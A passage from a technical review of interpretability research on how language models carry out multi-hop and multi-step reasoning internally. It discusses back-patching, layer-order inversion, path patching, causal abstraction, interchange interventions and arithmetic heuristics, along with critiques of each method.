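Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing between the two positions. They blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. They combined this with two ways of reading the bridge at the last token. At least one of the three methods detected the information in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. Counting a detection by any one of the three methods makes a high rate easier to reach, but the blocking experiment at least tests whether the model uses the information, not just whether it can be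 read.

The exact layers probably depend on the wording. For prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", Yu and colleagues place the step that combines Mozart with "mother" in layers 20 to 31 of Llama 2 7B, whereas Biran and colleagues found the bridge at about layer 9. The two teams also used different measurements, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

#### Back-patching

If the hops run in sequence, a model might fail because it resolves the first hop too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact that the second hop needs. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions where the model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong. Their method, back-patching, has three steps:

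1. Run the model on the question and store the activation vector at one position after a late layer.
2. Run it on the same question again, but insert the stored vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the run continue, so that the vector passes through the intervening layers a second time.

Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, it worked best when the vector went from an upper layer to a lower one, as one would expect if the second hop depended on facts stored in lower layers.

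The success rates are less impressive than they seem, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Some successes could come from a disturbance that happened to move a correct answer from near the top into first place. A control could show how many by inserting vectors from unrelated questions the same number of times. Biran and colleagues present the rates as a measure of potential and say that the method is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

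There are other explanations for why a model fails to combine two hops it knows. *Back Attention* attributes many errors to the bridge outcompeting the answer, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) links success to how consistently a model represents the bridge in different contexts. The back-patching results fit the hop-by-hop hypothesis, but they are indirect evidence for the order of the hops.

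#### Models trained on multi-step tasks

The evidence for sequential steps is clearer in models trained specifically on multi-hop tasks. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with a fixed number of hops, fitted a separate probe for each bridge entity, and then patched one hop's entity at a time, keeping the others the same. The models looked up the bridge entities layer by layer.

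A network can carry out steps in sequence but in a different order from the one a person would choose. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Brinkmann and colleagues of a small transformer that finds paths through tree diagrams. The transformer works backwards from the goal, one level per layer, and handles several sections of the path in parallel, so its steps are ordered within each section but not between sections. An experimenter who expected a single forward sequence could have mistaken this for disorder.

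### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that the hop-by-hop hypothesis fails on longer questions. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and a known entity at each one, and tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, both small by current standards. They kept questions for which the model answered the whole question and every single hop correctly. With Patchscopes, they then found the average layer at which each entity first became decodable:

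| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the question's subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer becomes decodable before the first bridge, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token of these questions, the whole order is reversed, with the answer first at layer 4.24, followed by the third bridge (6.08), the second (13.18) and the first (19.43). On two-hop questions, neither model shows this inversion on average, so earlier studies limited to two hops could easily have missed it.

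Only one of the six rows in the table shows the inversion. GPT-J shows the usual order even at four hops, though on only 42 questions. The inversion is still a problem for the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which no trace of the answer can appear until the model has resolved the bridges. How serious this problem is depends on what an early decoding means.

#### Could it be noise?

Patchscopes is unreliable in early layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce random text there, which often includes well-known countries and cities, and some of these will be the right entity by chance. Averaging the layer of first success makes the problem worse, because a single chance match in an early layer counts as the first success. Liu and colleagues follow Biran and colleagues' version of the method, in which each vector goes into every layer of the second prompt, with three attempts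 per layer. For a 32-layer model, that makes 96 attempts per vector.

To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of generated texts that least resembled the question. They did this once across the whole dataset and once question by question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the results were:

| Filter | First bridge | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | 4.24 | 1.37 layers |
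| Across the dataset | 5.93 | 5.76 | 0.17 layers |
| Within each question | 5.88 | 5.10 | 0.78 layers |

The answer remains ahead, but with the dataset-wide filter its lead is too small to mean much.

A count of individual questions is more convincing. Among the Llama 3 questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were decodable, the answer came strictly before the bridge in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions (95% confidence interval for four hops: 61.0% to 77.4%). A constant amount of noise would not produce that increase. But the averages for two-hop questions show no inversion, so the 37.2% means that either the method often gets the order wrong for individual questions, or the model doesn't answer many two-hop questions in hop-by-hop order either.

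#### Could it be association?

A model may also guess an answer from the wording of a question before it has retrieved any facts. For a question about the official language of the country where an author was born, "English" is a good guess whoever the author is. This guess would be decodable early and would often be right.

The filters don't exclude such guesses, because they keep text that resembles the question, and a plausible guess may well do so. The model had the facts for every single hop, but it could still have taken a shortcut. Pan and colleagues report that when one research team removed shortcut-prone questions, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

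A direct control would be to replace the subject of the question with an unrelated name and run Patchscopes again. If the old answer can still be decoded at layer 4, the early signal came from the rest of the wording. Another control would be to count how often other plausible answers, such as "French", can be decoded at the same layer.

Liu and colleagues' own explanation is close to association. They propose that early MLPs recall many facts related to the question, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. They call the early answer an "intuition-like" signal and don't claim that the model has worked through four hops by layer 4.

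They also tested whether this signal affects the answer. They ran the model with noise added to the question's subject, then copied single activations from that run into a normal one and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, which has no inversion on average, early activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, which has the clear inversion, the effect at the last token was much weaker than at the subject, so the model relies relatively little on the early activations at the end of the question.

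The inversion is therefore good evidence against inferring the order of computation from the order in which entities become decodable. This applies to studies that support the hop-by-hop hypothesis as well as those that oppose it. A weaker version of the hypothesis remains possible, in which the model forms an early guess but its final answer still depends on bridges that it resolves in sequence. To test that version, one would run the asymmetry test on each pair of neighbouring hops, using questions the model can't answer by guessing.

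### Do longer questions use more layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that the pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models they examined use more of their layers for a four-hop question than for a two-hop question. One might have expected a difference, because sequential steps need successive layers.

One of their methods, residual erasure, replaces the residual stream at one token and layer with an average taken over other text. If the answer changes, the model was still using that token's information. In an arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B used all the tokens until about the middle of the network. The numbers needed for later steps did not stay important until later layers than the other numbers, although they should have if the model needed the result of an earlier step first.

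They also calculated a depth score for each question. They skipped each layer in turn at the earlier tokens and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. If e_l is the size of that effect for layer l, the score is

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

which is the average layer number, weighted by effect. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE, or with the difficulty of problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded by level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) later found much the same across three tasks, from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they were based on.

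These results are weaker evidence against sequential hops than they first appear. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 questions for each number of hops or level of difficulty. Sequences of different lengths can also have the same average layer. For example, the average is 10 for two hops in layers 5 and 15, and for four hops in layers 5, 8, 12 and 15. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out computation at the position that produces a token, where Biran and colleagues place the second hop.

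Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which may dilute the effect further. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that when a fact takes several tokens to write, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

Comparing the layers also removes part of the apparent conflict. In Biran and colleagues' table, both entities become decodable by about the middle of the network in every model. A model could therefore resolve two hops in sequence and still make as little use of its second half as Csordás and colleagues observed. Researchers still disagree about how important that half is. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found in layer-removal experiments that the middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning, although the results varied with the task, the measure and the model.

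#### Family stories

Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to avoid several of these problems. Each story has between 2 and 10 relations and ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model completes with a single word. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length. To see when the answer formed, they applied the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix as though that layer were the last.

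In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. In patching experiments with up to 30 stories per condition, the models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens for longer stories.

The models used those extra layers partly by starting sooner. In longer stories, information left the changed word in earlier layers. This would not raise a depth score that averages layer numbers, and might lower it. Information also began to reach the final token in earlier layers in stories made up mostly of brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited.

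Training on the task made the pattern clearer. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with all their weights retrained on the stories, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. The last relation in a story reached the final prediction first, and the first relation reached it last. A chain of family relations can be worked out from either end with the same result, so correct answers alone could not reveal this order. The order was less distinct in models with only their attention weights retrained. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on it made little difference.

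#### Repeating layers

Models that pass their input through the same layers several times provide another kind of evidence. *SanSi* (2026) describes and tests one such model on two artificial tasks where every problem needs an exact number of dependent steps. A model counts as handling a number of steps if it is at least 75% accurate on problems of every length up to that number. On one task, the model handled 3 steps after one pass through its layers, 6 after two and 11 after four, although its training problems had at most 8. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters handled only 3 steps on each task.

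*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) let existing language models skip or repeat layers and found that harder inputs generally needed more executed layers. Both results support the idea that dependent steps require additional layers. But both experiments change the usual forward pass, so neither establishes that an ordinary model computes the hops of a factual question in successive layers.

### The order of written reasoning

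Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the order of the sentences may not be the order of the computation. A later sentence can use a result from an earlier one. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cabannes and colleagues that found attention heads doing this, for example by attending to "Step 4" while the model produced "Step 5". But the model could also compute an answer before writing the first sentence and then write steps that lead to it, or do two steps in one pass and write them out separately. Pan and colleagues also cite work in which models reached correct answers even though the worked examples in their prompts contained invalid reasoning, so the content of written steps may matter less than it seems to. To test the order, a researcher can change the result in an early sentence, let the model continue, and check whether the later steps and the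 answer change to match. The researcher can also try to decode the answer before the first step appears. If that succeeds, replacing the early answer with another would show whether the model uses the written steps to reach its conclusion or writes them to fit a conclusion it has already computed.

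## Testing whether one step feeds the next

Two steps compose when the second takes the result of the first as its input. A network can pass the earlier tests even if its steps don't compose. For example, it might use the sum a+b only to determine how many digits the answer will have, and calculate the product from a, b and c without using that sum.

To show that one step feeds another, a researcher has to change the first step's result, make sure the change reaches the second step, and check that the second step's output matches what the procedure would produce from the new value.

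### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching doesn't show which route a change took. If a researcher replaces the output of a head in layer 4, every later component can read the new value, and any of them might be responsible for the effect. Path patching lets only a chosen receiver see the donor's value. In the version that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, the steps for one sending head and one receiver are:

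1. Run the network on the base and on the donor, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the base again, giving the sender its donor value and freezing every other attention head at its base value. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
3. Run it on the base once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Measure the output.

The freezing in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. But Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. For example, if a head carries *a* to the position of *b* and an MLP there adds the two, a path patch from that head to a later one will show that the heads are connected, but not that an addition happens between them.

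The receiver can also be the residual stream after the last layer. The patch then measures the sender's direct effect on the output. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an extension of the method that handles any number of paths at once.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a way to state and test claims about which routes through the network a behaviour depends on. Composition is a stronger claim, because it also specifies what travels along the route and what the receiving component does with it. Path patching can test that too, if the researcher predicts the patched output in advance instead of only measuring how far performance falls.

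### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides these predictions. It treats both the network and the procedure as causal models, which are sets of variables and mechanisms. The network's variables are its activations. A researcher can then make the same interchange intervention on both models and compare the results.

An alignment map assigns each variable of the procedure a set of the network's activations and a rule that turns their values into a value of the variable. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons compare the inputs x₁ and x₂ by computing ReLU(x₁−x₂) and ReLU(x₂−x₁). The procedure's variable is whether the inputs match, and the rule is that they match when the two neurons have equal values. Neither neuron represents the variable alone, and the map discards how far apart the inputs are. A map can also leave out whole layers, as this one does with the network's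 second hidden layer.

Let L be the network and H the procedure. The function τ translates a complete state of the network into values for the procedure's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the procedure. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the procedure with it. The two results must match on every variable, including the intermediate ones.

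Most experiments measure only the final output, but measuring the intermediate variables too is a stronger test of composition. Suppose a researcher changes a from 2 to 6 in (a+3)×4. If the network computes the sum first, the activations for the sum should change from representing 5 to representing 9, and the output should change from 20 to 36. Measuring the sum tests whether a feeds into it, which the output alone can't show.

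In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) classify path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, which fixes a variable at the value it takes in a run that already contains a swap.

### A donor swap in arithmetic

Suppose the base is a=2, b=3, c=4, with output 20, and the donor is a=6, b=1, c=10, with output 70. A researcher thinks certain activations hold the sum and replaces them with their donor values. The output depends on what those activations supply to later steps:

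| What the replaced activations supply | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2+3)×4 | 20 |
| The sum | 7×4 | 28 |
| Only a | (6+3)×4 | 36 |
| Only b | (2+1)×4 | 12 |
| Only c | (2+3)×10 | 50 |
| The product a×c | 60+12 | 72 |
| The product b×c | 8+10 | 18 |
| The finished answer | 70 | 70 |

An output of 28 is good evidence because it is neither input's answer, so the network must have combined something from the donor with the base's 4. An output of 20 means that later steps don't read the sum from these activations, though they may read it from elsewhere. An output of 70 means that the activations already hold the answer, or everything needed to work it out.

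But an output of 28 doesn't establish that the network adds first. Suppose it follows products-first, and the researcher patches the position of b, before c has appeared in the prompt. The activations there may hold a and b as two separate numbers. The swap replaces both, and the network then computes 6×4=24 and 1×4=4, which add up to 28. Testing more donors wouldn't help because, by the distributive law, both procedures always give the same output.

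Swapping a product tests whether the network uses it to compute the output. Suppose a probe can decode a×c at a later position. The researcher replaces the base's 8 with the donor's 60 and leaves b×c at 12. If the products are the intermediate variables, the output should be 72. If later computation doesn't use a×c, the output should stay at 20. Together with the earlier result of 28, an output of 20 would favour the sum-first algorithm, provided that no second copy of a×c survived the swap. The patch must also leave b×c unchanged. If it replaced both products, the output would be 70, the same output as swapping the finished answer would give.

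Sum-first and products-first therefore predict the same results when the inputs are swapped, but different results when the intermediate variables are swapped. A researcher should test the intermediate variables of each rival procedure as well as those of the favoured one.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let xᵢ be the base and x′ᵢ the donor in pair i, let s be a variable of the procedure, and let S be the activations that the map assigns to it. Over n pairs,

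IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ L(xᵢ; S ← S(x′ᵢ)) = H(xᵢ; s ← s(x′ᵢ)) ]

The first term in the brackets is the network's output on the base with S taken from the donor. The second is the procedure's output after the same swap. The function 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, so the IIA is the share of pairs on which they agree.

Some pairs can match the prediction even if the hypothesis is wrong. If a, b and c are random whole numbers from 1 to 9, the base and donor have the same sum in about 7% of pairs, so activations that the network never uses would score about 7%. They have the same c in about 11% of pairs, so activations that already hold the final answer would score about 11%. Researchers can avoid this by using only pairs where the predicted output differs from both the base's answer and the donor's.

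The outputs on failed pairs are also worth reporting, because the score doesn't show them. If the IIA is 80% and most of the failed pairs still give the base's answer, the network may have a second copy of the sum. If most of them give the answer expected from swapping *a* alone, the activations probably don't hold a finished sum on those inputs.

### Searching for the right subspace

A network rarely keeps a variable in neurons of its own. Several variables usually share the same neurons, each along different directions in the space of activations, so replacing a whole vector can change more than the researcher intended. Distributed alignment search, a 2023 method, looks for the directions that belong to one variable:

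1. Choose a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with k directions at right angles to one another.
3. For each training pair, replace only the part of the base's vector that lies along these directions with the donor's.
4. Adjust the directions so that the network becomes more likely to give the output the procedure predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on pairs that the search hasn't seen.

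If the columns of the matrix V are the k directions, the swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + VVᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

The search needs a candidate procedure from the start, because that procedure supplies the target outputs for training. A high score on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence for the procedure, and even a high score on new pairs can be misleading.

A network that follows products-first might hold a and b as two separate numbers, so h=(a, b). Suppose the base has h=(2, 3) and the donor has h=(6, 1). The search could find the direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the sum varies. Swapping along that direction gives h_new=(3, 4), which has the donor's sum of 7 but neither input's a or b. The network computes 3×4=12 and 4×4=16, and outputs 28. The same direction would work for every pair, so the IIA for the sum would be 100%, although the network never adds before it multiplies.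 Projecting h onto the direction does the addition, much as a linear probe can. The product therefore still needs to be swapped, even when the patch is narrowed to one dimension.

Distributed alignment search at least restricts the map to linear subspaces. With no restriction, a flexible enough map can make almost any procedure fit.

### A multi-step procedure in a large language model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to test a multi-step procedure in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model read short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model had to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. It was right 95.2% of the time when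 neither character could see the other.

The proposed procedure for these stories is:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are 2.
2. Store the numbers of the character and container alongside each drink.
3. Look up the numbers of the character and container in the question. For Carla and the cup, these are 2 and 2.
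4. Find the drink stored with those numbers, and retrieve the drink's own number, 2.
5. Find the drink with that number, and output its name, coffee.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a "lookback". The model keeps two copies of a reference, one next to information that a later position may use (the address) and one at that later position (the pointer). An attention head builds its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, so it attends to the position whose address matches the pointer and copies the information stored there. Steps 3 and 4 make up the first lookback, and step 5 is the second. The two lookbacks compose because the number that the first retrieves is the pointer for the second.

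#### The swaps

Prakash and colleagues tested the steps on 80 pairs of stories per experiment, using only base stories that the model answered correctly. In the experiments on the final token, the donor story has the characters and containers in reverse order and new drinks. The base story's answer is "coffee", its second drink, and the donor's is "tea", its first. Under the procedure, the result depends on what the final token holds when it is swapped. If it holds the drink's name, the model should answer "tea". If it still holds only the drink's number, the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which, like the 28, is not the answer to either input.

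| Activations replaced | What the swap changes in the procedure | Predicted answer | Layers where the model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks frozen | The original numbers | Beer | 20–34 |
| Both drinks in the story | The numbers stored with each drink | Beer | 33–38 |
| Final token | The number of the drink | Beer | 34–52 |
| Final token | The name of the drink | Tea | After 56 |

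The last swap worked in all 80 cases. The model also answered "beer" consistently when Prakash and colleagues patched the final token at any layer from 34 to 52. The change from "beer" to "tea" is strong evidence that the model first has a reference to the drink and later uses it to fetch the name. A probe for the drink's name could have shown when the name appears, but not what the model used to find it.

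The first row includes a control. The numbers at the words "Carla" and "cup" feed both the address and the pointer. If a swap changes both, they still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the researcher freezes the numbers at the drink words, which hold the addresses, the swap changes only the pointer, so the model should pick the other drink. The results fit both predictions. If the swap just caused a general disturbance, it is not obvious why it would change the answer only when the drink words were frozen.

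For their subspace experiments, Prakash and colleagues used a method similar to distributed alignment search but more restricted, because it selected from a fixed set of directions without rotating them. They collected activations from 500 samples, calculated the main directions in which these varied, and trained a mask to select which directions to swap. At the final token, swapping the selected subspace gave the same results as swapping the whole vector.

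#### Are there really two lookbacks?

These swaps leave some doubt about whether the model uses two separate lookbacks. In the stories, the first character always uses the first container and the first drink, so the numbers for character, container and drink always agree. A simpler procedure would keep the character and container numbers at the final token and use them to fetch the drink's name directly, without retrieving a separate number for the drink. Swapping the final token would produce "beer" under this procedure too. The 28 raised the same difficulty, since it could come from a+b or from a and b separately. Stories in which the second character's drink comes first would distinguish the two procedures.

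The timing gives some support for an earlier lookback. Swapping the drinks' activations worked best in layers 33 to 38, so the model seems to have read something from them well before the name arrived at the final token. But the second lookback, at layers 52 to 56, also searches the numbers stored with the drinks, so under the proposed procedure the swap should keep working until then. Copies of these numbers at other positions might explain why the effect was strongest so much earlier, but the proposed procedure doesn't include them.

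Prakash and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode that is otherwise precise enough to run, but it doesn't cover every question in their dataset. For example, if the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the numbers are 1 and 2, and no drink has that pair. The correct answer is "unknown", but the pseudocode has no instruction for this case, so it returns nothing.

#### When one character can see the other

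Other stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." For these stories, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model creates a reference at that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about the character Bob can see.

In one experiment, the answer to the base story was "unknown", and in the donor story the character could see the other's actions. Patching the visibility sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both sets of tokens together did. This is expected if the address is in one set of tokens and the pointer in the other, because replacing only one of them leaves a mismatch.

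The joint patch is less decisive than it seems because it covers nearly all the text after the story's events. It would probably also succeed if the model moved the information across gradually, over several layers. Prakash and colleagues also did not establish what this lookback retrieves. Blocking attention between sentences gave results suggesting that it retrieves the other character's number, but they describe this as speculation.

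Their evidence from other material is also limited. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, they found signs of the character's number and of the final lookback, but couldn't repeat all the experiments because the stories don't allow such controlled changes. There is good evidence that Llama 3 70B uses this procedure to retrieve a drink by reference in the original short stories, but weaker evidence for the exact number of steps.

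### When the next step cannot read the result

A network may be able to do both steps and still fail to combine them, because the first produces its result in a form that the second can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) demonstrated this with small models trained on artificial facts. Each first-hop fact maps a subject a and a relation r₁ to a bridge entity b, and each second-hop fact maps b and a relation r₂ to an answer c. The models were tested on whether they could answer (a, r₁, r₂) with c for combinations absent from training.

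To test whether the first hop's result could serve as the second hop's input, researchers ran a GPT-2 model on (a, r₁) and stored the activations at the position of r₁, where the model was about to output b. They then ran it on (b, r₂) and inserted the stored activations at the position of b. If the model treated its own result as equivalent to the input b, it should still have answered c, but it never did for combinations outside the training data.

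Training did not require the two forms of b to match. The output form can be any internal state that makes the model give b the highest score, even if it differs from the vector the model learned for b as an input token. So a model can learn both kinds of fact perfectly without relating one form to the other.

#### A fix that may bypass the second step

Lin and colleagues added examples in which the model received b and had to output b, which they call an "identity bridge". When each subject had only one first-hop relation, accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100% in models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, but it fell steadily as the number of relations per subject grew to nine.

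They argue that this mostly isn't composition. Their evidence comes from a much simpler model, in which each input token adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible output:

scores = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₜ) W

Here E₁ to Eₜ are the learned vectors of the t input tokens, and W is a matrix that turns their sum into scores. This model ignores the order of its inputs and has no intermediate step in which it could find b. It can still learn the two-hop task when each subject has one relation. With the added identity examples, the input b learns to give high scores to both b and c. Training favours solutions in which related tokens share structure, so the input a, which already gives b a high score, also comes to give c a higher score. Under certain assumptions, Lin and colleagues proved that c then scores highest on every new combination, and that another token outscores it without the identity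 examples.

As the number of relations grew, the standard GPT-2 models became less accurate, as did the simple model. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2 also learns a direct association between subject and answer. This evidence is indirect, because a network that composed its steps could also do worse on harder data. Swapping b for another entity, as in the earlier experiment with France and China, would be a more direct test. If the model relies on an association between a and c, the answer should stay the same.

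Higher weight decay or smaller initial weights substantially improved accuracy on the harder versions. These changes also brought the activations for (a, r₁) closer to those for b, as expected if the second hop could now use the first hop's result.

The mismatch may be less severe in pretrained language models. Lin and colleagues found that versions of the OLMo model could reliably repeat a bridge entity when asked, so ordinary text may already teach a model to connect b as an input with b as an output. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and tested prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. When a model had learned to answer the full question, it usually also gave the right city a higher probability on the shortened prompt. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut from the novel to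 the city. But a model might also infer that the question is about the author, because novels aren't born, and then carry out both hops.

#### A fact stored in the wrong layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* presents a related failure in an eight-layer transformer. The training data had 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. The two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own. Whether it could combine two facts depended on the second one. The last column gives the results for a modified model:

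| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in two-hop training | Also in two-hop training | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Also in two-hop training | Over 80% | 97% |
| Also in two-hop training | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 84% |

The first hop worked, since the position of the first relation held a representation of the bridge entity after layer 5. The experimenters replaced this representation with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. Late in training, the model still gave the right answer, so the second hop could use the entity regardless of which fact had produced it. They also replaced the activations at the second relation with those from a question that had a different answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating an answer already stored there.

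Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 made little difference for single facts, so the model looked them up in the lower layers. In two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The second lookup therefore had to happen in the upper layers, but the model had used its lower layers to learn the facts that it never saw in two-hop questions.

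The looped model uses the same weights for its upper four layers as for its lower four, so the upper layers can look up anything the lower ones can. Its results were much better, although the paper gives 84% for the hardest case in one place and 60% in another. Looping also changed the format of the first hop's result. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's representation as that result and its representation as an ordinary input rose from −0.003 to 0.81.

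Looping supplies the missing facts and aligns the formats at the same time, so it can't show whether missing facts or mismatched formats had prevented composition. A second experiment suggests that the missing facts mattered a lot. The experimenters trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, using activations from layer 5 as inputs. This substantially improved accuracy on the two cases that had failed, without aligning those activations with the model's ordinary inputs. The upper layers apparently could learn to read the existing format once they had the facts to look up.

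Lin and colleagues' transplant could be adapted for arithmetic. A researcher would run the network on "6+1=", store the activations that hold the computed 7, and insert them at the position of the "5" in "5×4=". The sum needs to differ from 5, because a transplanted 5 would give 20 just as the ordinary "5" does. If the multiplying step can read a computed sum, the output should change to 28. If the output doesn't change to 28, the network might still compose the steps in (a+b)×c, using a separate component that reads computed sums in their own format. A failed transplant therefore rules out only one way of connecting the steps, and the researcher would still need to swap activations within (a+b)×c itself.

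## Testing whether one procedure covers all inputs

The claim that a network computes (a+b)×c by adding first applies to every input, but a successful swap shows only what the network did with one pair of inputs. Averaging the results of many swaps can hide large differences between pairs.

Suppose networks A and B both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 81%, meaning that 81% of swaps give the output that sum-first predicts. Network A adds first on every input, but the researcher's patch fails at random in 19% of swaps. Network B adds first on 90% of inputs and has memorised the answers to the rest. A swap works in B only if the base and the donor both belong to the 90%, which happens 0.9×0.9=81% of the time. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore can't distinguish A from B, and the share of questions they answer correctly may not either.

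### Three tests

The simplest test is to report results for each input instead of an average. For each base, the researcher measures the share of swaps that work across many donors. This share would be about 81% for every input in network A, while in network B it would be 90% for most inputs and zero for the memorised tenth. The researcher can then look for what the failures have in common, such as a sum above 9, and check the pattern on new inputs.

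Another test uses inputs outside the trained range. Someone who can add in columns can add longer numbers than any they have practised with, but a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum near 1,500. Failure is ambiguous because the network may have the right procedure but no usable representation of the larger numbers, so it helps to repeat the swaps on the new inputs as well as measure accuracy.

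The researcher can also make the network repeat the same step more often. If each repetition succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten in a row succeed 90% of the time and fifty in a row 61%. If accuracy changes erratically as the number of repetitions grows, that suggests the procedure changes with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compared three language models with a formula for accuracy whose parameters stay the same at every length. When the models added longer and longer numbers, the formula fitted two of them but not Gemini Pro, possibly because Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt told the models to use one digit-by-digit algorithm and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted all three. This supports the idea that Gemini Pro had been changing algorithms, but the new prompt also asked for the result of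 every intermediate step, which alone might have made the errors more regular.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Earlier studies identified language model components that take part in arithmetic but did not fully explain how they produce the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the models use a general algorithm or rely on memorised answers. It covers four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

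Activation patching on prompts the model got right revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. With everything outside it replaced by average values, the circuit preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score.

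Nikankin and colleagues then examined single neurons, which are the entries in an MLP's longer list of numbers. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic should cover. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

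Several heuristics together can give an answer that no single one gives. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 165, and a third promotes numbers ending in 8. The only number all three promote is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up the heuristics' contributions, so their order doesn't matter.

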